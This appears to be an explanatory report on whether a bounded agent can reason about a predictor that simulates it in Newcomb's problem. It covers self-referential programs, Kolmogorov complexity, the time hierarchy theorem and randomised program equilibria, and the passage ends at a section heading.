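# Can a bounded agent reason correctly about a predictor that simulates it?

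## What is the problem, and what counts as reasoning correctly?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose among actions. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A being, which later writers call the predictor, has often forecast the chooser's choices and, as far as the chooser knows, has never been wrong. There are two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, the predictor put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast.

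| | Forecast: closed box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There is a good argument for each choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the probability that the forecast is right, and assumes it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. One-boxers collect R × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxers collect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxers do better when R exceeds 0.5005. At R = 0.99, they average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it would be evidence for, therefore recommends one box. Causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it brings about, recommends two, because the choice cannot alter the contents of the closed box and both boxes together always hold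 $1,000 more than the closed box alone. According to Neal, fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

Nozick left the predictor's method open, and most later versions do the same. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) omits even the dollar amounts and specifies only a small sum, a large sum and a highly accurate predictor. The argument about evidence needs only modest accuracy, and Neal describes realistic set-ups in which statistical patterns among people would provide it. But Neal argues that a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the chooser's thoughts.

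### The predictor as a program

Simulation means running another program step by step to obtain its output, and it is easy to make exact when the chooser is itself a program. Vladimir Slepnev, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, writes Newcomb's problem as a program of three lines. A function called world() calls a function called agent() to settle what the closed box contains, calls it again to see which boxes it takes, and returns the payoff. The agent can read the source code of both functions. Adding a time limit gives the running example. Let A be the agent's program and P the predictor:

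```
P:  run A on the description of the game, for at most N steps
    if A has output "one box" by then, put $1,000,000 in the closed box
    otherwise, leave the closed box empty
```

Afterwards the agent runs A on the same description and collects the contents of whatever it takes. A is deterministic unless stated otherwise, so the two runs agree, and P's prediction is always correct if A finishes within N steps. If A takes longer, the closed box is empty whatever A chooses. The description includes the full text of P, which contains the text of A. This self-reference does not create a contradiction. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses an agent and a universe that refer to each other by quining, a technique for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

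Several arguments conclude that a bounded agent A cannot reason correctly about a predictor P that simulates it. P contains A, so a model of P seems to need more memory than A has. P also has to run A, so it seems P must take longer than A does. And if A did work out P's forecast, A could do the opposite and prove the forecast wrong. Whether any of these arguments succeeds depends on what "bounded" and "correctly" mean in it, and those meanings vary between the arguments.

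### Three limits on an agent

The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A universal Turing machine reads the rules of any other machine from its tape and imitates that machine step by step, as the predictor P does with the agent A.

In this report, a "bounded agent" has a finite program and a finite budget of steps and memory for each decision, and it must act within that budget. The budget makes this stricter than computability. A task is computable if some Turing machine eventually completes it, however much time and memory it uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A finite program alone wouldn't limit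 either, because every Turing machine has one by definition, and a program of a hundred characters can run for longer than the age of the universe. Much of the mathematics concerns agents that are merely computable, or not even computable, and a theorem about those agents may not hold for bounded ones.

Suppose A searches every possible proof about its own payoff before it chooses. Its program is short and its search is computable, but if the search takes N + 1 steps, P finds no output in time and A loses the million. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian make a similar criticism of what they call calculative rationality, which means eventually returning the choice that was right when deliberation began. A chess program can be rational in this sense and still deliver its move 10<sup>50</sup> times too late. They propose looking for the best program that a given machine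 can run in a given environment, and they define an agent's behaviour so that every moment spent computing counts as an empty action. A slow program and a fast one with the same final answer then behave differently, and P would also treat them differently.

### Four standards of success

An agent describes P correctly if its program or memory contains text that specifies exactly what P does. This is a weak requirement, because a reasoner can know a program and the language it is written in without knowing what the program outputs. This is called logical uncertainty. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper on the subject by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. According to the paper's abstract, there was not yet a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty.

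The second standard requires the agent to correctly work out P's output, "full" or "empty", before acting. The agent can run P from start to finish or deduce the output from P's text, which sometimes takes only a few lines.

Good probabilities for the output are harder to define, because the output is a logical fact. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a known program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who has not done the calculation is unsure of the answer, but could settle it by further thought, without any new observation. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Any true claim about a digit of π is implied by "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.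 By the same reasoning, a perfect Bayesian who knows the text of P and all its inputs already knows what is in the box.

Garrabrant and colleagues draw on earlier literature to list weaker requirements for a reasoner with limited computation. One is calibration, meaning that about 30% of the claims to which the reasoner assigns a probability of 30% should turn out true. This can only be checked over a series of games, because in any single game the closed box is either full or empty. Another requirement is approximate coherence, which here means that the probabilities of "full" and "empty" should not add up to more than 1, even while the reasoner can't verify either. A third is that the reasoner should not be certain of anything without proof.

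The fourth standard, choosing well, requires a measure of success, and people disagree about which measure to use. From here on, this report uses the payoff a program earns when it is put into the game and P simulates that same program. Demski and Garrabrant call this viewing the problem from outside, and they warn that an agent inside the problem cannot view itself this way. By this measure, a prompt one-boxer earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxer earns $1,000. A causal decision theorist may reply that the comparison should hold the contents of the box fixed, and that taking both then always earns $1,000 more. The dispute may matter less for P than for Nozick's being. Neal defends causal decision theory but argues that it recommends taking one box when the predictor works by accurate simulation, because the chooser cannot tell whether it is the simulation.

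Some simple programs show that an agent can meet one standard and fail another. The constant program outputs "one box" without reading its input. The self-reading program inspects its own code, finds that every path through it ends in "both boxes", infers that P will leave the closed box empty, and takes both. The late program reads P correctly but overlooks its own running time, so it expects a full box and outputs "one box" at step N + 1.

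The digit program plays a variant of the game in which P sets N to zero if a particular remote digit of π is a 7, and to an ample number otherwise. The program can't compute the digit within its budget. It knows that it will quickly output "one box", so it assigns a 90% probability to the box being full and takes one box.

| Program | Describes P | Works out P's output | Good probabilities | Payoff |
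|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | no | no | no | $1,000,000 |
| Self-reading | yes | yes | yes | $1,000 |
| Late | yes | no | no | $0 |
| Digit | yes | no | yes | $900,000 on average |

The self-reading program is right about everything but earns a thousandth as much as the constant program, which has no beliefs and earns the most. So a proof that A cannot compute P's output would not show that A must choose badly, and a proof that A can hold a perfect description of P would not show whether A can foresee what P does.

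### Learners, coins and oracles

The running example gives A the text of P. An agent without that text has to learn what P is from experience, and the usual theory of such learning is Bayesian. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each a possible description of how its environment behaves, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting weight. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

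Demski and Garrabrant explain that this procedure guarantees that the learner's total predictive loss never exceeds that of a given hypothesis by more than the logarithm of one over the hypothesis's prior weight. If a hypothesis starts at 1/1024, the learner's loss can exceed its loss by at most ten bits over the whole future. The guarantee covers only hypotheses in the class, and a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight forever. When the learner must also predict other players, game theorists say that its prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what those players actually do. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) set out to satisfy this condition for a very wide class of players.

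Many priors favour simple hypotheses, and the usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million zeros have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, and the program's running time doesn't count. The Solomonoff prior uses the same idea. It is defined by running a random program on a universal machine, so each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

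A probabilistic Turing machine can also toss fair coins, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Wyeth and colleagues use such machines for the players and for the game. In the running example, if A tossed a coin to choose between one box and two, P's run of A and the real run would toss separately, so P would be right half the time and A would average $500,500.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of some fixed kind in one step. These can include questions that no Turing machine can answer in general, such as whether a given program halts. Theorists use oracles to find out what would follow if the answers were available.

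Some uncomputable functions can still be approximated. Wyeth and colleagues call a function limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that converge on its true value, even if the program can never determine how close they are. They call a function estimable if a program can compute it to any precision chosen in advance. The difference matters a lot to an agent with a deadline, because a function that is only limit-computable gives it an estimate of unknown accuracy.

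### Agents inside the world they reason about

Most theories of rational choice put the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He presses buttons, watches the screen, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing without having to think about himself. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward over all computable environments and is itself uncomputable. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds this into its hypotheses, each of which is a whole universe that may contain the learner. Demski and Garrabrant's example of an embedded agent is Emmy, who has no clean boundary for inputs and outputs, is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, can reason about and alter herself, and is smaller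 than the world around her. They infer from her size that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of her environment. A is in her position, because its choice enters the game twice, once as the agent's act and once as a step inside P. P contains an exact copy of A, so it is a simple case for checking Demski and Garrabrant's inference.

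## Must an agent be larger than a predictor that contains a copy of it?

Demski and Garrabrant explain their claim about Emmy in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, part of their online series on embedded agency. They argue that because an agent is part of its environment, a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent. That self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room for the rest of the model.

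A predictor seems to make matters worse. P contains a copy of A, together with the code that runs the copy and fills the box, so P is larger than A. If a full model of P is at least as large as P, then A would have to be larger than P to contain one. The argument can also be made without mentioning size. If P has a perfect model of A, and A has a perfect model of P, then A has a perfect model of itself. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), held that a perfect self-model is impossible for an agent that reflects on itself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to worlds that contain predictors, such as Newcomb's problem, and concludes that no manageable set of hypotheses is likely to include a complete description of such a world. The paper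 uses this to motivate infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent keeps sets of probability distributions and picks the action whose worst case is best.

### Three meanings of "larger"

"Larger" can refer to the length of a program's description, the memory needed to hold its complete state at one moment, or the number of steps it runs for. These can differ greatly for the same program.

| Program | Length of description | Memory for its data | Steps |
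|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a trillion zeros | a few hundred bits | a trillion bits | about a trillion |
| Counts from 0 to 2<sup>100</sup> | a few hundred bits | about 100 bits | more than 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Stores a million random bits and outputs the first | about a million bits | about a million bits | a few |

A model of P needs as much memory as P if it is a bit-for-bit copy of P's state. But a model can also be a text that specifies exactly what P does, which meets the first of the four standards of success. Such a text can be much smaller than P's state, just as a one-line program can write a trillion zeros. Kleene's recursion theorem settles whether A can hold one for P, since that is a question about descriptions.

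### Programs that contain their own text

The logician Stephen Kleene published the theorem in 1938. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), he had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program long before anyone built a computer.

At first sight such a program looks impossible. To print its own text, it would need to store that text as a string. The string is part of the program, so it would have to contain itself, and so on without end. The solution is to store an incomplete text and use it twice. This Python program prints itself exactly:

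```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` is a template of the whole program with a gap, marked `%r`, where the string itself belongs, so it never contains a complete copy of itself. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of `s` and prints the result. (`\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign.)

John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the machine as having a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape. The tape holds a blueprint of the other three parts but not of itself. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, the constructor builds a new machine from one of the copies, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine.

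Kleene's theorem extends this from printing to any computation. If we treat every program text as a number, programs can take other programs as inputs. The theorem is as follows.

**Theorem.** Let f be a computable procedure that always halts and turns any program text into another program text. Then there is a program e such that e and f(e) behave identically on every input.

Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a short proof. For any program x, let q(x) be the text of this program:

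```
on input z:
    run x on its own text, x
    if that run halts with output v, run program v on z
```

Computing q(x) only requires inserting x into the template, so q always halts, even if x would run forever on its own text. The procedure "apply q, then apply f" is therefore computable and always halts too. Let b be a program that carries it out, and let e = q(b). On input z, e first runs b on b, which halts and outputs f(q(b)) = f(e). Then e runs f(e) on z. So e and f(e) give the same result for every z, which completes the proof.

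The two programs behave alike, but their texts can differ. Higuchi's example is the procedure that adds one to a program's number. Some program e behaves exactly like program e + 1, even though the two have different numbers.

To give a program access to its own text, take any program G with two inputs, t and z. Let f(t) be the program G with t built in as its first input. The theorem then gives a program e that, on input z, does what G does on inputs e and z, so e behaves as if it had received its own source code as an input. If G prints its first input, e prints itself. If G simulates its first input for up to T steps, e simulates itself for up to T steps, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called "introspection". *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses the technique to construct a set of tiles that simulates itself, and notes that there is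 "no chicken-and-egg paradox", because one can write the instructions before knowing the full text.

### An agent that holds its predictor's text

The theorem makes it easy to build an agent with a correct description of the predictor that runs it. The construction starts with a template, which is P's text from the running example with a blank where the agent's program belongs. Its first line is `run ____ on the rules of the game, for at most N steps`.

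Let G(t, z) be a program that fills the blank with t, passes the completed text and the rules z to some decision procedure D, and outputs D's choice. By the theorem, there is a program A that does on input z what G does on inputs A and z. When A runs, it fills the blank with its own text, which produces the exact text of the predictor that simulates A.

The completed text is longer than A's program because it also contains the template around it. A can still write the text out if it has enough working memory, which for a million-bit program is a little over a million bits. If A can read its own program from memory, it needs even less, since it can keep just the template and a note that the blank refers to that program.

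Zhang and colleagues observe that self-reference of this kind doubles the cost of each new function, because the code has to appear once as working instructions and once as data. That is true of the Python program above, in which the `print` instruction appears twice. But a program can also store its instructions only as data and run them from there:

```
s = 'print("s = %r; exec(s)" % s)'; exec(s)
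```

This program also prints itself, and its `print` instruction appears only once, inside the string that `exec` runs. Kleene's proof works the same way, since e contains b once and a fixed amount of code for running it. So A's program only needs to be as long as D and the template together, plus a constant.

### How much longer is the predictor's description?

Write K(N) for the Kolmogorov complexity of N, and K(P | A) for the length of the shortest program that prints P's text when it receives A's text as input. Then

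K(P | A) ≤ K(N) + c,

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language and the wording of the template, but not on A or N. To see why, write a fixed piece of code that contains the template and the following instruction: run the rest of this program to obtain a number, put that number and the input text into the template, and print the result. Follow this code with the shortest program that outputs N. The whole program prints P's text, and its length is c + K(N).

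A short fixed program can also extract A from P's text, so P can't be much simpler than A either. Their complexities are therefore close, whatever A does and however long P runs.

Suppose A's program is a million bits long and no shorter program outputs it. Let N be 2<sup>40</sup>. If the template takes 250 characters at eight bits each, it adds 2,000 bits, and N written in binary adds 41. With a few dozen more bits to mark where each part ends, P has a description of about 1,002,100 bits, roughly 0.2% longer than A. Writing N as a power of two would save a few bits, since the exponent 40 takes only six. No general method finds the shortest program for a number, but A doesn't need one because binary notation is short enough.

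P may run for more than a trillion steps, which takes about 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. If A has no memory limit and writes a new bit at every step, the state that P has to track grows to about 2<sup>40</sup> bits, or 137 gigabytes. P's program is only 0.2% longer than A's, but the state it tracks can be up to a million times the size of A's program.

The saving comes from the overlap between A and P. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the same principle to agents that are merely similar, and measures their similarity by how well their programs compress together. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours them. In the example, a universe with A and a predictor that simulates A takes about a million bits to describe. If the predictor instead simulates an unrelated million-bit program, the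 description takes about two million. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives the first universe about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> times the weight of any particular universe of the second kind. This extra weight is only useful to a learner whose hypotheses include universes that contain the learner itself. The ordinary Solomonoff prior leaves those universes out, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs learners that include them, by using a special kind of oracle to enlarge the set of hypotheses.

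### What counting proves

One version of the size argument is a theorem. A memory of m bits has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, and a system of n bits has 2<sup>n</sup>. If n is greater than m, at least two states of the system must correspond to the same state of the memory, so the memory can't be used to tell them apart. For example, a 10-bit memory has 1,024 states and can't record which of 2,048 states an 11-bit system is in.

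The theorem implies that a memory that is part of the system it describes doesn't have to use any bits to describe itself, because a fixed rule for reading it can specify that its own bits are the ones being read. Suppose a world consists of an m-bit memory and r other bits. The memory only has to describe those r bits, so it can record any state they might be in if r is no greater than m. A 10-bit memory in a 14-bit world can do this with four of its bits. In a 30-bit world, the same memory can distinguish only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible states of the rest of the world. The limit therefore comes from the size of the rest of the world, and it would be the same if the agent were observing those r bits from outside.

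This limit does apply to A and P. If A has m bits of memory, P needs m bits for its copy of A's memory, and more for its step counter, so A can't record every possible state of P. But A may still be able to describe the states P actually goes through. P is deterministic and starts from a known state, so its text and a step number together determine its state at that step. In the example, this takes about 1,002,100 bits for the text and at most a few dozen more for the step number, even when the state itself fills 137 gigabytes. Almost all possible states of that size have no description nearly that short, but P never reaches them. However, the general way to recover a state from its step number is to run P up to that step.

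An agent can also use a coarse model, which treats many different states as the same. A needs only one bit, whether the closed box is full or empty. The self-reading program of the previous section got this bit from its own code, without representing any intermediate state of the simulation. MIRI says that agents smaller than their world need coarse models, such as models that describe the world in terms of tables and chairs, but warns that models at different levels of detail may contradict one another. A coarse model of P could therefore be wrong about the box, whereas P's full text is exact.

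### Must a self-model be as big as the self?

Critics on online forums have objected that the size argument, taken literally, would prove that self-printing programs don't exist. One of them also denied that a part must be smaller than the whole. Suppose A is a long program that contains the full text of its world, and A′ is a short program that always does the same thing as A. If the world contains A′ instead of A, the world's text can be far shorter than A's, and A can still correctly regard the world as one in which it acts. For instance, A might analyse P for a thousand lines and always output "one box", while P simulates a one-line program that outputs "one box". To see how its choice affects this world, A would still have to work out that the two programs are equivalent.

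Defenders of the argument replied that source code is only part of an agent. A self-printing program doesn't print the contents of its registers and memory, or the voltages in the computer's circuits. Similarly, a neural network's code may not be enough to explain why it failed at a task, because the failure may depend on what the network learned in training. One defender compared a complete self-model to a map with a region that shows the entire map in perfect detail, which would need an endless series of smaller maps inside it.

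The critics answered that a program can recompute its own past states from its text if it takes no outside input. It can also inspect much of its memory directly. A defender accepted that an agent may be able to look up any fact about itself over time, and claimed only that it can't represent all those facts at once.

This disagreement has little effect on the running example. P starts its copy of A from the beginning, on a known input, so A's text and the rules of the game fully specify the simulation. The disagreement would matter for a predictor that scanned a person's brain mid-thought, because the simulation would start from a state that the person has never recorded.

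*A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* shows how a machine can store a model of itself that includes uncertainty, rather than only a fixed text. It describes a Turing machine that receives inputs and random bits at every step. A short list of rules gives the probability of each part of the machine's next state, given its current state. The same rules apply at every step, so a finite text covers an unlimited future. The machine can store these rules on its own tape, using a self-reference trick like the one above, and use them without writing out the whole future. But some questions about the model have no well-defined answer, and others take longer to answer than the machine has before it must act.

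Demski and Garrabrant accept much of this. They qualify their claim that an agent can't hold an exact model of its environment with "at least not in any straightforward way". They also allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. In their view, the problem is that standard Bayesian theory can't describe such an agent, because it doesn't allow for logical uncertainty.

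The agent built above is in this position. Its decision procedure D receives the exact text of P, but the construction works for any D, including one that ignores the text and always outputs "one box". The text determines whether the closed box is full, but finding out still takes a calculation. If D runs the text to find out, it starts a simulation of A, which fills in the blank and starts another simulation of P, and A's budget runs out before any of these runs produces an answer.

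## Can an agent and its predictor simulate each other?

An agent that runs its predictor's text soon exhausts its budget, and removing the budget doesn't help. Suppose A has unlimited time, P has no step limit, and each runs the other to decide what to do:

```
A:  run P; if P fills the box, output "one box", otherwise output "both boxes"
P:  run A; if A outputs "one box", fill the box, otherwise leave it empty
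```

Neither program ever produces an output, because A waits for P, which waits for another copy of A, which waits for another copy of P, and so on without end. The rules themselves are consistent, since both programs would satisfy them if A took only the closed box and P filled it, or if A took both boxes and P left the closed one empty. The programs reach neither outcome because no copy ever returns a result.

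### The time inequality

Let t<sub>A</sub> be the number of steps A takes before it answers, and t<sub>P</sub> the number P takes. A step-by-step simulation needs at least one step for every step of the program it simulates, and the simulator needs at least one more to act on the result. If A finishes a simulation of P before answering, then

t<sub>A</sub> ≥ t<sub>P</sub> + 1.

If P also finishes a simulation of A before answering, then

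t<sub>P</sub> ≥ t<sub>A</sub> + 1.

Together these give t<sub>A</sub> ≥ t<sub>A</sub> + 2, which no finite number satisfies. A faster computer makes no difference, because t<sub>A</sub> is measured in steps, not seconds.

So at least one of the two programs must stop its simulation early, find a shortcut faster than running the other program, or reason another way, such as by proving a fact about the other's output. David Lewis and Jane Richardson used the same inequality in 1966 to answer an argument that people are unpredictable in principle.

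The inequality doesn't determine which program can't simulate the other. It also restricts only step-by-step simulation, which neither the self-reading program nor the constant one-boxer from the first section needed.

### The running example with a limit of a billion steps

Let P's limit N be 10<sup>9</sup>, and assume that simulating one step takes two steps. Suppose first that A simulates P for 10<sup>6</sup> steps and outputs "one box" if it has no result by then. P finishes its simulation of A in about 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> steps and fills the box. A's million steps cover only 500,000 steps of P, a quarter of P's run. Those steps of P cover the first 250,000 steps of another copy of A, which is itself simulating another copy of P. Each level gets half as many steps as the level above it, so there are at most about 20 levels, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. A gets no result from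 its simulation, so it outputs "one box" and collects $1,000,000.

Now suppose A thinks for 10<sup>10</sup> steps. P simulates only the first tenth of A's run, which takes P about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps, then stops and leaves the box empty. Because P's limit guarantees that it stops, A can simulate P to the end, in about 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps. A then knows that the box is empty and that the most it can collect is $1,000.

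| Steps A thinks for | P's simulation of A | A's simulation of P |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>6</sup> | finishes | stops a quarter of the way through |
| 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | stops a third of the way through | stops three quarters of the way through |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | stops a tenth of the way through | finishes |

In the middle row neither simulation finishes. The inequality allows at most one success and doesn't promise any.

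If the slowest agent knows that it will think for more than 10<sup>9</sup> steps, it can conclude that P will run out of time just by comparing two numbers. But if it then answered at once, it would no longer think for 10<sup>10</sup> steps, and the conclusion would be false.

### Is there a shortcut for every program?

The time hierarchy theorem rules out any general method for forecasting programs faster than they run, so the inequality can't be avoided that way. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965, and textbooks now usually give a sharper one for Turing machines with several tapes.

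**Theorem.** Let f(n) and g(n) be time limits for inputs of length n, where some machine can count off g(n) steps in about g(n) steps. If (f(n) log f(n)) / g(n) tends to zero as n grows, then there is a yes-or-no problem that some machine solves within a constant multiple of g(n) steps but no machine solves within a constant multiple of f(n) steps.

For example, some problems take about n<sup>3</sup> steps, and no cleverness brings them down to n<sup>2</sup>.

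The proof uses a diagonal argument, and the same idea applies directly to forecasters. Suppose a program F could take any program x and work out, within N/2 steps, whether x outputs "one box" within N steps when x receives its own text as input. Then we could write this program D:

```
on input x:
    run F on x
    if F answers yes, output "both boxes"
    otherwise, output "one box"
```

Suppose D is run on its own text. If F predicts that D will output "one box" within N steps, D outputs "both boxes". If F predicts that it won't, D outputs "one box" after a little more than N/2 steps, which is within the limit. F is wrong in both cases. If N is 10<sup>9</sup>, any forecaster that takes at most half a billion steps is wrong about some program that answers within a billion.

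This shows only that F fails on D, and F may be quick and correct about many other programs. Suppose A adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10<sup>9</sup>, one at a time, and takes one box if the total is even. P would hit its step limit before A finished. A predictor that used the formula n(n + 1)/2 would get 500,000,000,500,000,000 almost at once and correctly predict one box.

The theorem can't rule out a fast forecast of what any particular agent will do in a single game. The agent has only two possible answers, so one of the programs "print 'one box'" and "print 'both boxes'" forecasts it correctly in a few steps. The difficulty is finding out which program is correct, and for some agents there may be no faster way than running them. A predictor that specialises in one kind of agent can still be much faster than the agents it predicts.

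### Stopping the regress with a coin

Another solution is to let the programs make random choices. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version he describes in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a player who defects gains $1, and a player who cooperates gives the other $3. Both players get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but each player gets $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

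In Oesterheld's setting the players submit programs, and each program can read the other's text. An obvious program runs the opponent and copies its action, but two such programs never stop. Oesterheld's program adds one line:

```
with probability ε:  cooperate
otherwise:  run the opponent on this program, and copy its action
```

When two copies of this program meet, the chain of simulations continues beyond k runs, counting the real one, with probability (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. This tends to zero as k grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same kind. The average number of runs L therefore satisfies L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε. The average number of simulations is one fewer, (1 − ε)/ε.

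For ε = 0.05, a chain averages 20 runs, 19 of them simulations. Just over half of all chains end within 14 runs, and about 1% are longer than 90. A bounded agent therefore can't guarantee that it will finish, but it can make the risk of running out of time as small as it likes by setting aside more time.

The inequality doesn't apply here because every copy tosses its own coin. The opponent's simulated run has the same average length as its actual run, but the two are independent, so neither program has to run longer than the other actually does.

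These averages are for programs that call each other directly as subroutines. If every level used two steps to simulate each step of the next, the time spent per level would double, while the chance of reaching each level would fall by only 5%. The average running time would then be infinite, even though the chain would still end with probability 1.

Filan objects that simulating back and forth is wasteful because a smaller ε means a longer chain of simulations, while programs that cooperate by finding a proof don't have this problem. Oesterheld largely agrees and suggests that a program could analyse its opponent's code before running it.

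### What the coin costs in accuracy

Two copies of Oesterheld's program always cooperate, because every chain of simulations ends with a copy that cooperates and each copy above it does the same. The program can err against other opponents. With ε at 0.05, it cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects, earning $0.95 on average while the defector earns $1.15. The defector would have earned $3 by cooperating, so nobody gains by submitting a program that always defects. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own program.

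The same device works in Newcomb's problem. 5% of the time, P fills the box without simulating A, and otherwise it simulates A. 5% of the time, A takes one box without simulating P, and otherwise it simulates P and takes one box if the simulated P fills the box. Every chain of simulations ends in "full" or "one box", so the box is always full and A always earns $1,000,000. An agent that always takes both boxes would find a full box 5% of the time and average $51,000. If P and A each skipped the simulation only 1% of the time, P's error against two-boxers would fall to 1%, but the average chain between P and A would lengthen to 100 runs.

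A coin may also fail to end the simulations if a program simulates two opponents at once. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider three players whose programs each run both of the others with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply faster than the coin stops them. The chance that they all eventually finish is ε/(1 − ε), about 5%.

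Their remedy is for each program to read a random sequence that determines, before it simulates anything, how many levels of simulation to run. It then passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so they have fewer levels left. Storing results for reuse keeps the average running time finite. When all the players share one random sequence, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a result that any achievable outcome can be stable if it gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

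The result fails without a shared sequence. In one example, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces evenly, run off with 14, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split at a small cost. A pirate's program can defect only when its own depth is high, and the others detect this only when their depth is higher still. No simulation-based programs can make it stable for all three to cooperate every time.

### Simulating both players together

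A single device can also run the simulations for all the agents. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a device that shows two agents a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents have the same device, so they first watch a simulation too. To prevent an infinite regress, the device skips the simulation with some small probability, say 1%, each time. Only the real agents' actions affect payoffs, and the agents can't tell whether they are real.

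A single simulation without further levels would not sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who had watched it would know that they are real, that nobody will watch them, and that defecting earns $1 more. With the full device, an agent that has watched any number of simulations has only a 1% chance of being real. Suppose both agents defect whenever they have seen a defection. An agent that defects first gains $1 if it is real, but if it is simulated, it causes the real agents to defect and costs its real counterpart $2. Cooperation is therefore stable.

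The paper proves that this game is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, because its agents act first and have nothing to watch. If the device agrees to simulate with probability p, the real encounter comes after exactly k simulations with probability p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p). In a repeated game whose payoffs shrink by a factor p each round, round k + 1 has the same share of the total weight. Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same on average in both games, and the folk theorem for repeated games carries over. As in repeated games, the agents may also settle on defection or on a very unequal outcome.

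In the prisoner's dilemma, this cooperation breaks down if the agents know that the device can run only a fixed number of simulations. Suppose the limit is three, and the device runs each requested simulation with probability 80%. An agent that has watched three simulations knows that it is real, so it defects. An agent that has watched two then has nothing to gain by cooperating, because the agents watching it would defect anyway. The same reasoning applies to agents that have watched one simulation, and then to those that have watched none. Kovarik and colleagues note that some other games allow cooperation even over a fixed number of rounds.

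*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) avoids nested runs by having each player choose numbers instead of a program. A fixed formula turns both players' numbers into each player's probability of cooperating, and a coupling constant measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other's numbers. For the dollar amounts above, if this constant is greater than 1/3, players who start near the midpoint and adjust their own numbers for selfish gain move towards cooperation. The model avoids the regress only because the formula sets in advance how each player responds to the other.

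### When only one side simulates

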